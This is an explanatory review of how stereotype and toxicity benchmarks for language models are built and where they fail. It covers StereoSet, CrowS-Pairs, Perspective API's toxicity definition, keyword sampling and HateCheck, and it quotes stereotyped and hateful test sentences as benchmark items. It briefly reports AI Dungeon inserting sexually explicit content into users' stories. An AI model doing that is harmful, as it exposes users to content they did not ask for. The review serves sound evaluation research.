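| Several changes at once | "He is Asian and nerdy. / She is white and outgoing." | Race, gender and trait all change together. |
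| Different topics | After a sentence about Spain's economy, one option is about bulls and the other about technology. | The model may respond to the topic. |
| Wrong or ambiguous answer | A supervisor berates an accountant for not following "her" protocol. | The protocol could belong to either person. |
| No valid contrast | Bengali textiles are "rich" or "stimulating". | Neither word expresses a stereotype. |
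| Incommensurable groups or traits | A boy is stubborn like "an Italian" or "a spoiled brat". | A nationality and a kind of behaviour are not alternatives. |
| Names as proxies | "Julius" or "Tom" enters a prison cell. | The names may not signal race reliably. |
| Logical failure | Vince was "poor" or "rich", so he had very little money. | Only one version makes sense. |
| Several stereotypes at once | A labourer persuades a clerk because "he" or "she" was stronger. | Gender, occupation and strength are mixed. |
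| Unrelated sentences | After a Ukrainian woman smiles, the options describe a man's city or his degree. | Neither option concerns the group. |
| Unnatural text | Saudis wear "turbans" or "hair". | Nobody writes like this. |
| Unmarked groups | A "straight" or "gay" man fires a gun. | Writers rarely mention that someone is straight. |
| Uneven baselines | A construction worker's "wheelbarrow" or "wheelchair" gets stuck in gravel. | Wheelbarrows are more common on building sites anyway. |

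Unmarked groups, which people seldom name explicitly, are hard to avoid in this kind of test. For example, people often write "gay man" but seldom "straight man", because they treat being straight as the default. If a pair names both groups, one of its sentences will sound unnatural, but leaving out "straight" means the comparison is no longer controlled. A low probability for "straight man" may therefore be due to the rarity of the phrase and not to the stereotype.

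### Faults of whole datasets and metrics

Some problems appear only across many items. Blodgett and colleagues found little analysis of which stereotypes each dataset covers. The items reflect US crowdworkers and US employment statistics, but researchers use them on models trained on English from around the world. Nobody had checked how well the datasets cover stereotypes about people who belong to several groups at once, such as Black women. Nangia and colleagues allowed their crowdworkers only one bias category per sentence pair, because multiple categories made the labels much less reliable.

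StereoSet consistently uses country names in its race category. In CrowS-Pairs, workers often chose white people, Christians or Americans as the contrasting group, even when the original sentence was about something else. They replaced "poor" with "white" 18 times and "mentally ill" with "white" seven times, so a score from such a pair mixes class or disability with race.

The metrics weight every test equally, so a test about a bet on a Scottish horse counts as much as one that makes a vicious claim about an ethnic group. They also record only which sentence the model rates as more probable. If both sentences are so improbable that the model would never write them, the ranking may not matter in practice. If both are demeaning, a good model should give both a low probability, which the ranking doesn't measure. CrowS-Pairs corrects for the frequency of the words that differ between the sentences,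 but this can hide a general tendency to favour sentences with male pronouns.

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs also lack tests of statistical significance, which matter most for small categories. BERT's score of 61.7 for disability in CrowS-Pairs represents 37 of 60 pairs. A model choosing at random would score at least that far from 50 about 9 per cent of the time. For WinoBias, Zhao and colleagues did test whether their differences in accuracy were significant.

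The 50 per cent target can hide complete bias. Suppose that a benchmark has 50 tests about one group and 50 about another. A model chooses the stereotype every time for the first group and never for the second:

(50 + 0) / 100 = 50%

The invented model gets a perfect score even though it chooses the stereotype for one group every time. Nadeem and colleagues partly anticipated this, because they define the ideal score as 50 for every term, not just for the whole dataset. But their headline figure is an average over terms, so high and low scores can cancel out. Their hypothetical ideal model only has to choose equal numbers of stereotypes and anti-stereotypes across all terms, and the invented model does that too.

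A better summary would average the distance of each group's score from 50. The invented model's scores of 100 and 0 are both 50 points away, so the model would get the worst possible result.

Published results show milder cases. RoBERTa-base, which Nadeem and colleagues call the least stereotypical model they tested, scored 50.5 overall. It scored 53.6 on the items with a blank and 47.4 on those with a following sentence, so two small deviations from 50 in opposite directions produced an almost ideal average. When the team calculated probabilities the way CrowS-Pairs does, the same model scored 58.5. A combination of several models scored 77.8 on items for the term "mother" and 46.6 on those for "Muslim".

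Even if a model scored the same for every group, 50 per cent might not be a good target. In their slides on the paper, Blodgett and colleagues ask whether this target means accepting a model that produces stereotypes fairly often. The answer depends on the anti-stereotype. A model that chooses "women are weak" over "women are people" half of the time is clearly behaving badly, but an even split between "women are weak" and "women are strong" is easier to defend.

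### How common the faults are

Blodgett and colleagues estimated how many tests had no faults and counted those with only basic problems of control and consistency, which are the easiest to repair.

| Dataset | No faults | No faults, or only basic ones |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, items with a blank | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, items with a following sentence | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, grammar settles the answer | 38% | 48% |
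| WinoBias, world knowledge needed | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

WinoBias and Winogender, which researchers wrote, were much better than the two sets that crowd-workers wrote. Even if the basic errors in the crowd-written sets were corrected, at least 90 per cent of their tests would still have a more serious fault.

The samples are small, but sampling error does not change this conclusion. If 3 tests in a sample of 100 are sound, the share of sound tests in the whole dataset is probably between 1 and 9 per cent. The labelling raises more doubt, because the people who invented the codes also applied them, and the paper reports no measure of how often they agreed.

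An in-house editor later labelled the same samples, and his results differ sharply for Winogender. Blodgett and colleagues found faults in 42 per cent of its 120 templates, or about 50. The editor recorded only seven faults, although his published counts leave out some of the codes. Blodgett and colleagues regard his counts as lower bounds, because people notice different faults. But if a trained reader misses most of the faults in a dataset, either the faults are subtle or the codes are too loose.

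The editor found many more faults in the crowd-written sets. He judged that a third of the CrowS-Pairs sample did not contrast a more stereotypical sentence with a less stereotypical one. About half of the StereoSet items with a following sentence had inconsistent topics. The criticism of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs therefore does not depend on the authors' own labelling. The figure for Winogender is much less certain.

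The result is also partly due to the strict standard, under which a single fault disqualifies a test. Nangia and colleagues had crowd-workers check samples from both datasets, and accepted 80 per cent of the CrowS-Pairs items and 62 per cent of the StereoSet items. The workers looked for a stereotype or anti-stereotype, decided which sentence was more stereotypical and checked that only the words for the group had changed. They did not judge whether the text was natural or the groups were comparable, so a pair can easily pass this check and fail the later one.

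Another objection is that the code for power differences presupposes a definition of stereotyping. Blodgett and colleagues say that they look only for a clear and consistent idea of stereotyping in each benchmark and do not test it against a predefined one. Yet a pair with no power difference is faulty only if stereotyping requires such a difference. Applying the code is fair to CrowS-Pairs, whose designers restricted the benchmark to disadvantaged groups, but less fair to StereoSet, whose definition includes an over-generalised belief about Norwegians even without any imbalance of power. Dropping the code would change the overall result little, however, because the editor applied it to only 16 and 20 per cent of the two StereoSet samples and 8 per cent of CrowS-Pairs.

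### Later checks and repairs

The inventory counts faults in the items but does not measure how much they change a model's score. Névéol, Dupont and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence on this in *French CrowS-Pairs*. They repaired the English dataset while translating it, and found 22 pairs with unnecessary differences in wording, 64 in which a further change altered the meaning, and 64 that mixed two kinds of bias, such as "poor" and "white".

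The repairs hardly changed the results. BERT scored 60.5 on the original pairs and 60.9 on the revised ones, and RoBERTa scored 65.4 and 65.2. *BLOOM* (2022), which describes a large multilingual model, used the revised set and also noted that its results are much the same as the original's.

This is only weak evidence that the faults are harmless, because the team changed at most 150 of the 1,508 pairs, about a tenth, whereas Blodgett's team found faults in 97 per cent of their sample. Most of the faults they listed probably remained. The revision also did not change the metric. FrALBERT, a French model, scored 55.9 on the French pairs overall, but 38.9 for age and 81.3 for sexual orientation.

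The translators also asked volunteers to sort sentences by type of bias. Only half of the answers matched the original category exactly, and 18 per cent linked the sentence to no bias. In one example, a woman called Marie shrieked at a spider. The sentence fits a stereotype about women, but it could also be an ordinary remark about Marie.

Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý (2023) argue in *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* that StereoSet's method would fail even with perfect items, because it has no control group. If a model assigns a higher probability to "lazy" than to "diligent" in a sentence about women, StereoSet counts this as a stereotype. It doesn't check whether the model does the same for men, which could happen simply because "lazy" is a more common word.

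Researchers rewrote StereoSet's gender items for the opposite gender and tested RoBERTa-base on both versions. The model chose the stereotypical word in 71 per cent of the original items and 64 per cent of the rewritten ones. Across the English datasets for gender, race and profession, between 30 and 43 per cent of the apparent stereotypes were stronger for the control group. More frequent words also tended to get higher scores.

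Pikuliak and colleagues propose subtracting the control result. For a stereotypical word s, an anti-stereotypical word a, an original group G and a control group C, the new score is

f = log[P(s | G) / P(a | G)] − log[P(s | C) / P(a | C)]

Suppose a model assigns "lazy" four times the probability of "diligent" for women and three times for men. StereoSet would count this as a full instance of stereotyping women, but f, the difference between the two log ratios, would be only log 4 − log 3, or about 0.29. If the ratio were four for both groups, f would be zero.

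The corrected score f averaged above zero in every dataset, so some bias remained after the correction, though the result for a small Slovak dataset was not statistically significant. For individual items, f agreed with the older scores only a little more often than chance. The new score has weaknesses too, as some Slovak results reversed when the team changed the verb's tense. The team advises against using existing word-filling tests and prefers to measure bias in the tasks that systems actually perform.

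Such tasks have their own problems. In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) reworded two benchmarks in ways that should not affect social bias. In Winogender, they replaced words with synonyms or added adjectives and clauses such as "who just returned from the beach". They counted how often a system gave different answers for "he" and "she".

| System | Original | Clause after the occupation | Clause after the other person |
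|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT | 5.8% | 4.5% | 10.3% |
| UnifiedQA, small | 5.8% | 5.5% | 8.0% |
| UnifiedQA, large | 15.4% | 23.5% | 15.8% |

SpanBERT and the small UnifiedQA model scored the same on the original sentences. SpanBERT looked the less biased of the two when the clause followed the occupation and the more biased when it followed the other person. These differences are small. With 240 male-female pairs, 5.8 per cent is only 14 pairs, so a few changed answers can reverse a ranking. The increase of roughly 19 pairs for the large UnifiedQA model is harder to dismiss.

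The other benchmark, BiasNLI, tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The correct answer is always neutral, because a sentence such as "The doctor bought a bagel" does not show whether the doctor is a man or a woman. A higher share of neutral answers therefore means less bias. When Selvam and colleagues made both sentences negative, one system's share of neutral answers fell from 41.6 to 13.4 per cent while another's rose from 15.3 to 20.0, which reversed their ranking. The paper's text describes the fall as a reduction in bias, but by its own metric bias increased.

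Some of the rewordings were flawed. The added adjectives included "cruel" and "beautiful", which may carry gender stereotypes, and one supposed synonym replaced gum disease with cavities. The added clauses and negations are better evidence because they add no obvious information about gender. They show that a system's difficulty with grammar can look like bias or hide it.

Both pronoun tests came with warnings against reading too much into a good result. Rudinger and colleagues wrote that Winogender can show that a system is biased but cannot prove that it is not. Developers have still used Winogender to compare models.

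The two crowd-written datasets also remained in use. *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025) used both to look for bias, and *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) still lists the paired design of CrowS-Pairs as a major strength. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) used the two datasets as case studies because they are so similar, and examined how far differences in their data explain their different results.

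### Which faults depend on sentence pairs

Blodgett and colleagues expect similar faults wherever researchers use contrasting pairs to measure harm. Many toxicity benchmarks score one text at a time instead. Incommensurable groups, several changes at once, confused anti-stereotypes and unsuitable default groups are failures of comparison, so they cannot occur in a single comment with a toxicity label. The 50 per cent target cannot occur there either, because it requires two options. These faults can occur when researchers change the group named in a toxicity test, as perturbation audits did in 2026.

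The remaining faults can occur in any benchmark, even one that makes no comparisons. A benchmark can have an unclear definition, items that do not contain what it is meant to measure, ambiguous correct answers or gaps in coverage. Its designers can use names to infer race, though names are unreliable signs of it, give trivial and serious cases equal weight, or omit significance tests. Scores for different groups can also cancel out when averaged.

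Whether some construction flaws count as faults depends on where the text comes from. A spelling mistake in one half of a CrowS-Pairs item spoils the comparison between its two sentences. In a toxicity benchmark made of real online comments, a detector has to handle such mistakes, so correcting them would make the test less realistic.

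## Defining harmful language: what counts, who is harmed and in what setting

Most toxicity benchmarks label one text at a time, so each label depends directly on a definition of harm. Researchers use many words for harmful language, including toxic, abusive, offensive, hateful and uncivil. They disagree about what these words cover, so a text that counts as harmful in one dataset can count as harmless in another.

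### One sentence under six definitions

The invented sentence "Immigrants always get the council flats first" contains no swearing, insult or threat, and its label depends on the dataset. *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020) collects the definitions behind six English datasets. They include eleven criteria that Waseem and Hovy wrote for tweets in 2016, a definition that Davidson and colleagues used for tweets in 2017, and the guidelines for HatEval, a 2019 set of tweets about immigrants and women. *Define Your Terms* (2024) gives a broader test that Sap and colleagues used in 2019. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of tweets in African languages, uses the categories hate, abuse and neutral.

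| Definition | Part that matters here | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| HatEval | Presents an ethnic group as competing for government resources | Hate speech |
| Waseem and Hovy | Distorts views of a minority with unfounded claims | Hate speech, if the claim is false |
| Davidson and colleagues | Expresses hatred of a group, or intends to humiliate or insult it | Not hate speech |
| Sap and colleagues | Could offend anyone | Offensive |
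| *AfriHate* | Expresses hate or encourages violence (hate); uses rude or insulting words (abuse) | Neutral |
| Jigsaw | Is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave | Depends on the reader |

"This bloody bus is late again" is not hate speech under HatEval's guidelines because it attacks nobody. But *AfriHate* lists swearing under abuse and requires neutral text to contain no bad language, so the same sentence could count as abusive there.

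Swearing and hatred often occur separately in real data too. Raters labelled 77 per cent of Davidson and colleagues' tweets offensive and only 6 per cent hateful, according to *A Unified Deep Learning Architecture for Abuse Detection* (2018). The offensive share is large partly because the team had searched for tweets containing terms from a hate-speech lexicon. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) adds that the raters were told to judge the whole tweet and not particular words, however offensive. In *THOS* (2023), another set of labelled tweets, about 55 per cent of the hate speech contains no offensive language. The paper contrasts a joke about someone's sunburn with one about someone's skin colour, which can be hateful without rude words.

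Researchers also disagree about how the categories fit together. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review, treats offensive language as broader than abusive language, because abuse involves intent, and places hate speech within both. But raters who see only a text often cannot tell what its writer intended. *Toward Disambiguating the Definitions of Abusive, Offensive, Toxic, and Uncivil Comments* (Pachinger, Hanbury and colleagues, 2023) compares 23 papers from several fields. One treats toxicity as a kind of offensive language, another treats offensive language as a kind of toxicity, and a third uses "toxic" and "abusive" as synonyms. One paper defines an abusive tweet as one that sounds dangerous, while two German competitions define abuse as giving a person a social identity that most people look down on. The 23 papers are not a systematic sample, but they show that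 the words have no agreed meaning.

### How far the categories overlap

Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner also tested whether categories with similar names contain similar messages. They represented each message as a list of numbers based on its words, averaged the lists for each category and measured the distances between the averages.

The hate speech in Davidson and colleagues' dataset was close to that in HatEval, but farther from that in Waseem and Hovy's dataset. Waseem and Hovy's sexist tweets were closer to the toxic comments in Jigsaw's public competition dataset than to the misogynous tweets in a dataset about misogyny. Jigsaw's toxicity category was not close to the "aggression" category in a set of Facebook comments, although both are umbrella terms for hostile language.

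This method compares vocabulary, so categories may also differ because their texts come from different platforms or concern different topics. The clearest evidence of confusion comes from within a single dataset. Jigsaw's competition instructions made obscenity and insult subtypes of toxicity, but Fortuna and colleagues found 317 obscene comments and 301 insults without the toxic label.

They then ran Perspective API on all six datasets and calculated F1, which combines precision with the share of harmful texts that a classifier finds. F1 for toxicity was higher on Davidson and colleagues' tweets than on Jigsaw's own comments. However, about 83 per cent of the tweets were hateful or offensive, while only 10 per cent of the comments were harmful. A program that flagged every tweet would score

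F1 = (2 × 0.83 × 1) / (0.83 + 1) ≈ 0.91

and the same program would score only 0.18 on the comments. The difference in F1 therefore says little about definitions.

The result for hate speech is more informative. Perspective did better on Davidson and colleagues' hate speech than on HatEval's, although hateful tweets made up a smaller share of the first test (about a quarter) than of the second (42 per cent). One likely reason is that HatEval's guidelines cover politely worded hostility, such as the sentence about council flats.

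### Jigsaw's definition

Jigsaw's definition has probably influenced toxicity benchmarks more than any other, because Perspective API made it easy to apply. Its key phrase, in Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, is "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Jigsaw is closing the service on 31 December 2026 (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*), but the definition will remain in older datasets and in Detoxify, an open-source classifier trained on Jigsaw's data.

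*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between its developers and women who had been targets of Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. The developers concluded that abuse stops people from expressing themselves, so moderation could protect speech as well as restrict it. They cited a Pew Research Center survey in which 27 per cent of American internet users had chosen not to post something after seeing someone harassed.

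The published definition has two conditions. A comment must be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable (R), and it must be likely to make people leave (L). Hartmann and colleagues point out that raters received the conditions as alternatives. According to Rieder and Skop, the instructions also counted a comment as toxic if it was "otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Suppose that 20 of 100 comments are rude, 10 are likely to drive people away, and 6 are both:

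- Published definition (R and L): 6 toxic comments
- Raters' instructions (R or L): 20 + 10 − 6 = 24 toxic comments

Four times as many comments would then count as toxic under the instructions as under the published definition. A rude joke between old friends could count as toxic, and so could a polite but graphic account of a murder.

The word "otherwise" could also mean that rudeness is one of several ways to make people leave. The two versions are closer on this reading, but the instructions then rest on the assumption that rudeness makes people leave. Raters can still mark a rude comment as toxic without considering whether anyone would leave.

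Versions of the definition also differ in whether "someone", "people", "a user" or "you" would leave. Almost any comment might make "someone" leave. Raters can report their own reactions if the word is "you", but they have to predict how strangers would behave if it is "people".

### Whether toxic language makes people leave

Researchers can test the claim about behaviour. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people to install a browser extension for Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, the extension hid text with a Detoxify score above 0.3 from a randomly chosen group. This removed 7 per cent of the posts, comments and replies the group would have seen and lowered the average toxicity score by 73 per cent.

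When the extension hid toxic language, people spent 1.3 minutes a day less on Facebook, a fall of 9 per cent. We would expect the opposite if toxic language drove people away. An index of engagement across the three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations, a small effect. They also spent 1.8 minutes a day more on other websites, where the extension hid nothing.

The team also ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read further hateful posts, but no such effect appeared for profane ones. They rated the profane post as more entertaining than a similar non-toxic post, and the hateful one as less so. A general toxicity category therefore combines texts that affect readers differently.

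Hartmann and colleagues cite observational studies with similar findings. Hostility towards an opposing group was the strongest predictor of sharing on Facebook and Twitter, and toxic Twitter conversations attracted more replies. This evidence is weaker because a controversial topic can produce both insults and replies.

None of these results shows whether a person left a particular discussion. Someone can abandon an argument but stay on the platform, and the targets of abuse may fall silent while onlookers keep reading. The Pew survey supports that possibility, although it relied on self-reports. The experiments are good evidence against the idea that toxic language generally drives readers away, but they do not rule out that it silences some people. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that Jigsaw's definition treats an effect that depends on the reader as a property of the text.

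### Six characteristics of harmful text

*Characteristics of Harmful Text*, by Maribeth Rauh and colleagues at DeepMind, offers a more detailed approach. It defines harm as the real-world effect on people that a metric is meant to approximate, and lists six characteristics for designers to consider.

| Characteristic | What the designer decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of harm | Which effect on people to approximate, and what is out of scope | "Anti-Muslim bias" needs a fuller definition. |
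| Representation, allocation or capability | Whether the harm concerns a group's portrayal, its share of resources or how well the system works for it | Less accurate answers about one group are a capability problem. |
| Instance or distribution | Whether one output is harmful, or only a pattern across many | One slur is harmful, but "he was a doctor" matters only if the model usually makes doctors male. |
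| Context | Which surrounding text, application and society to assume | Text that suits a news summary may not suit a customer-service chat. |
| Recipient | Whether the harm falls on the subject, the reader, the apparent author or society | A stereotype can harm a group whose members never read it. |
| Demographic groups | Which groups to include and how to recognise them in a text | "International bankers" can allude to Jews, while "redskin" can describe a potato. |

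In 2022, the team applied these characteristics to 17 benchmarks for text-generating models. The selection was not exhaustive, and some classifications required judgement. All 17 were in English, none was designed for a particular application, and none measured allocational harm. Only four tested for individual outputs that were harmful by themselves. Fourteen covered harm to the people a text is about, four to its readers, and three to its apparent authors.

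RealToxicityPrompts defines harm as toxic language "as measured by the Perspective API". This definition is circular, because whatever the API flags counts as toxic. Checking whether the API is valid requires a definition of toxicity that does not refer to it.

### Subject, reader and apparent author

RealToxicityPrompts contains prompts with "I", "you" and third-person pronouns, so its continuations could harm the apparent author, the reader or the person being discussed. The benchmark uses one toxicity score for all these cases, although the harms can be quite different.

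Two questions from PALMS, another benchmark in the review, illustrate harm to the reader and harm to the people being discussed. A wrong answer to someone who asks what to do about a possible HIV infection endangers that person, but a toxicity scorer would miss it if it were politely worded. A hateful answer to a question about whether two men should be allowed to marry harms gay people, even if the person asking is not gay.

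A system can also harm the person who appears to have written a text. AI Dungeon, a storytelling game, inserted sexually explicit content into its users' stories. In 2017, Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them", and the Israeli authorities arrested him.

Moderation can harm real people if a classifier wrongly flags what they write. In 2020, AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reported that Perspective gave the sentence "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" a 32 per cent probability of being toxic. With "French man" in place of "Black woman", the probability was 3 per cent. The comparison is poor because race, gender and nationality all change together, but 32 per cent is still strangely high for a sentence that only expresses agreement.

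The surrounding text can change a judgement too. "They should all be killed" sounds like a threat on its own, but not after "I launched experiments with a bug in them." Context can also make an innocent-looking reply offensive. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* found that people judged a higher proportion of comments toxic when they could see the context.

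Whether a word is harmful can depend on who says it. Reclaimed slurs, for example, are used by members of a group among themselves. A language model cannot belong to the group, and it is unclear whether readers would accept such a word from a model that claimed to belong.

*Characteristics of Harmful Text* uses Perspective API as a case study of how these differences affect benchmarks. Jigsaw designed the tool to help people moderate other people's comments, and it defines toxicity by whether a comment might make readers leave a discussion. Many language-model benchmarks use it to measure harm to the people a text is about. Researchers cannot change the definition to suit this purpose, and they inherit compromises that Jigsaw made to protect human free speech, which need not apply to a model. Novels and long chatbot answers may also differ too much from news comments for the score to mean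 much.

### Which faults of definition carry over

Several faults of stereotype benchmarks appear in toxicity benchmarks almost unchanged. Jigsaw's competition listed six types of toxicity without defining them, much as many bias papers leave bias undefined. "Hate speech" means different things in different datasets, as "racial bias" does in bias research. Labels in both kinds of benchmark can also be inconsistent. Some obscene comments lack a toxic label, and StereoSet's crowd-workers sometimes treated offensive language as a stereotype. Researchers also measure something other than the harm they name, as when they use toxicity scores to study hate speech.

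Other faults take a different form in toxicity benchmarks. In a stereotype benchmark, a pair may be faulty because it contrasts two groups with no difference in power between them. A hate-speech dataset may contain no pairs, but its designers still have to decide which groups the definition protects. Fact-checkers who labelled online speech for a project described by the Shorenstein Center asked whether right-wingers counted as a minority in an Indian state where they were outnumbered. The researchers answered that being outnumbered was not enough for a group to be protected, especially if the group used dehumanising language itself. A Kenyan fact-checker asked why politicians were not a protected group. Labellers cannot settle such cases from a definition that only uses the word "minority".

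Just as bias benchmarks can have unclear anti-stereotypes, toxicity benchmarks can have unclear definitions of harmless text. The Facebook dataset defines covert aggression as aggression that is not overt, which gives raters little help in telling it apart from ordinary sarcasm. In *AfriHate*, a harmless text such as the sentence about the bus can fail the definition of neutral because it contains swearing.

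The ideal result on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs is 50 per cent, whereas on a generation benchmark less toxicity is normally considered better. That standard is reasonable for slurs in a customer-service chat, but less suitable for a model that summarises reports of hate crimes or writes examples for training a toxicity classifier, since these tasks may require harmful language.

### One definition or several

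The main advantage of a general definition is that researchers can directly compare models tested on the same texts with the same definition and scorer. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective gave researchers in different fields a common reference point. Because new categories make datasets harder to combine, Fortuna and colleagues advise researchers not to invent a category for a concept that already has one, and to show how any new category relates to the existing ones.

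Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues (2022), in *Directions for NLP Practices Applied to Online Hate Speech Detection*, argue against a universal definition of hate speech. Defining it is a political task, they write, because the definition determines which groups deserve protection and which speech to punish. They want narrower definitions that state the place, culture and values they apply to. Hartmann and colleagues likewise want several instruments, each for a specific construct, instead of one general toxicity tool. They wrote a position paper and did not build or test such a system.

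Even a definition for a particular group may be too general. In a survey of 17,280 people, *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives* found that only half of the participants agreed with Perspective about content it rated 90 per cent likely to be toxic. Setting the threshold for each person improved accuracy by 86 per cent, compared with only 22 per cent for setting it by demographic group. People in the same group evidently disagree a great deal. Personal settings may suit a comment filter, but a benchmark needs a standard that applies to more than one person.

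Newer tools such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models that check text against a written policy, which makes it easier for researchers to use a different definition for each purpose. Hartmann and colleagues warn that this leaves the choice of definition to whoever writes the policy, and that people seldom keep track of different versions. Precise criteria can make labels more consistent, however. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (Hou, 2024) relabelled two datasets using explicit criteria for offensive language, and human and model labels agreed more often than under the original, more open instructions. Higher agreement is evidence of reliability, but the criteria could still be wrong.

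Separate labels for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on protected groups would keep some of the benefits of both approaches. Fortuna and colleagues recommend arranging such labels in a hierarchy, so that researchers can compare results for a narrow category or combine several into a broader one. A forum could count all four, while a study of hate speech could leave out profanity. Separate labels take raters more work, and they are comparable across datasets only if the datasets define the narrow categories in the same way. A single toxicity score may be enough to check whether an update has made a chatbot ruder, but researchers need a label for hatred towards Muslims to claim that the chatbot has become less hateful towards them.

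## Choosing the test texts: sampling, coverage and missing context

Toxicity benchmarks need examples of harmful language, which are rare in random samples. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) puts harmful posts at no more than 3 per cent of tweets. At that rate, a team that paid people to label 10,000 random tweets would find at most 300 harmful ones. Most teams have therefore looked for abuse where they expected to find it, written it themselves or had a language model write it, and each of these methods changes what the benchmark measures.

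### Searching by topic

Garg and colleagues distinguish two ways of searching for harmful texts. In boosted random sampling, researchers start with a random sample and add texts that are more likely to be harmful, such as comments by users whom a site has blocked for personal attacks. In topic-biased sampling, they start with keywords or subjects that attract abuse. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) points out that the word list limits which hate speech a dataset can contain. If a detector misses abuse that the search didn't find, this doesn't lower its score.

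Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, compared six datasets, none of them sampled purely at random. They reduced the labels to abuse and no abuse, then trained and tested the same simple classifier on each dataset. F1 was 88.2 on Jigsaw's competition comments, where 77 per cent of the abusive texts contained a word from a list of abusive words. It was 70.4 on a set of Facebook comments, where only 33 per cent did. We would expect F1 to be higher where more of the abusive texts contain such words, because insults and swear words are easy to learn. Waseem and Hovy's tweets were the exception, with an F1 of 80.5 even though only 44 per cent of the abusive ones contained a listed word.

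Waseem and Hovy's search returned many sexist tweets about women as football commentators, so "commentator" and "football" were among the words most strongly associated with abuse. When Wiegand and colleagues ran the classifier on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport, it flagged 70 per cent as abusive, although at most 5 per cent were. Removing 25 such words from the dataset lowered F1 from 80.5 to 74.7. In another dataset, "Hollywood" was one of the best predictors of abuse, because antisemites claim that Jews control the American media.

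Stereotype benchmarks have a similar fault when the two sentences of a pair are about different topics. A careful reader can spot that in a single pair, but no single tweet about football looks wrong, so researchers have to count words across the whole dataset to find the problem.

Fortuna and colleagues warn that keyword searches for slurs favour explicit abuse. Wiegand and colleagues compared six datasets and found more implicit abuse in those built around topics, but the datasets also came from different websites. Garg and colleagues report that when Razo and Kübler tried both ways of sampling on the same data, the source of the texts mattered more than the sampling method.

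### A few prolific authors

Most of the racist and sexist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset also come from a few accounts. Wiegand and colleagues found that one account had written 99 per cent of the racist tweets, and two accounts more than 70 per cent of the sexist ones. A classifier can do well on such data by learning how a few people write. Arango, Pérez and Poblete, in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (2019), calculated that a program that only recognised the two most prolific accounts would get an F1 of 87 per cent.

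Arango and colleagues then re-examined two systems with almost perfect published results, one by Badjatiya and colleagues from 2017 and one by Agrawal and Awekar from 2018. Both teams had mistakenly let information about the test tweets leak into training. Agrawal and Awekar, for example, had copied the hateful tweets before splitting the data, so many test tweets had a copy in the training set. Arango and colleagues corrected these errors, then made sure that no author had tweets in both the training and test data. The table gives F1 averaged over the categories.

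| Test | Badjatiya and colleagues | Agrawal and Awekar |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Errors corrected | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| No author in both training and test data | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| Trained on this dataset, tested on HatEval | 47.5 | 47.2 |

The third row exaggerates the effect of recognising authors. In the first two rows, the systems classified tweets as racist, sexist or harmless, while in the others they classified them only as hateful or harmless. The two most prolific accounts were also always in the training data, so the systems had few other writers of hateful tweets to learn from. Still, the drop in scores is far too large for the original scores to be a fair estimate of how well the systems recognise hate by authors they weren't trained on.

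Arango and colleagues tried to repair the dataset by allowing at most 250 tweets per person in each category and adding hateful tweets from Davidson and colleagues' collection. With half as much training data, F1 for hateful tweets in HatEval rose from 21 to 53 for one system and from 22 to 62 for the other. These gains overstate the improvement, because about 42 per cent of HatEval is hateful and a program that flagged every tweet would score 59. The retrained systems detected many more of the hateful tweets, but their precision fell to 45 and 48 per cent. Averaged over both categories, F1 rose by only 4 and 7 points.

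Checking for this problem requires knowing who wrote each text, and most datasets don't include that information. HatEval's organisers declined to provide it, citing privacy and arguing that detection should focus on language, not users. Dataset designers could avoid the privacy problem by publishing only how many texts each anonymous author contributed.

### Hand-written cases: HateCheck

Researchers who write their own test texts can decide exactly what each one tests. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) borrowed functional testing from software engineering, where testers check one function of a program at a time. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems flag people who quote hate to condemn it.

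The team ended up with 29 tests. Eighteen contain hate in different forms, such as threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings, and eleven contain harmless text that resembles it. Most cases come from templates, such as "I hate [group]", which the team filled with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators checked each case. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the team dropped the case and all others from the same template, which left 3,728 cases.

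The next table shows how often Perspective API was right in December 2020. The team used its score for attacks on identity, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Hateful text | Correct | Similar harmless text | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slur used as an insult | 66.0% | Slur reclaimed by the group | 28.4% |
| Swearing at a group | 100.0% | Swearing at nobody in particular | 98.0% |
| "[Group] are scum" | 98.6% | The same statement, quoted to condemn it | 15.6% |
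| Hate with a negation ("[group] lives do not matter") | 96.4% | Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | 3.8% |

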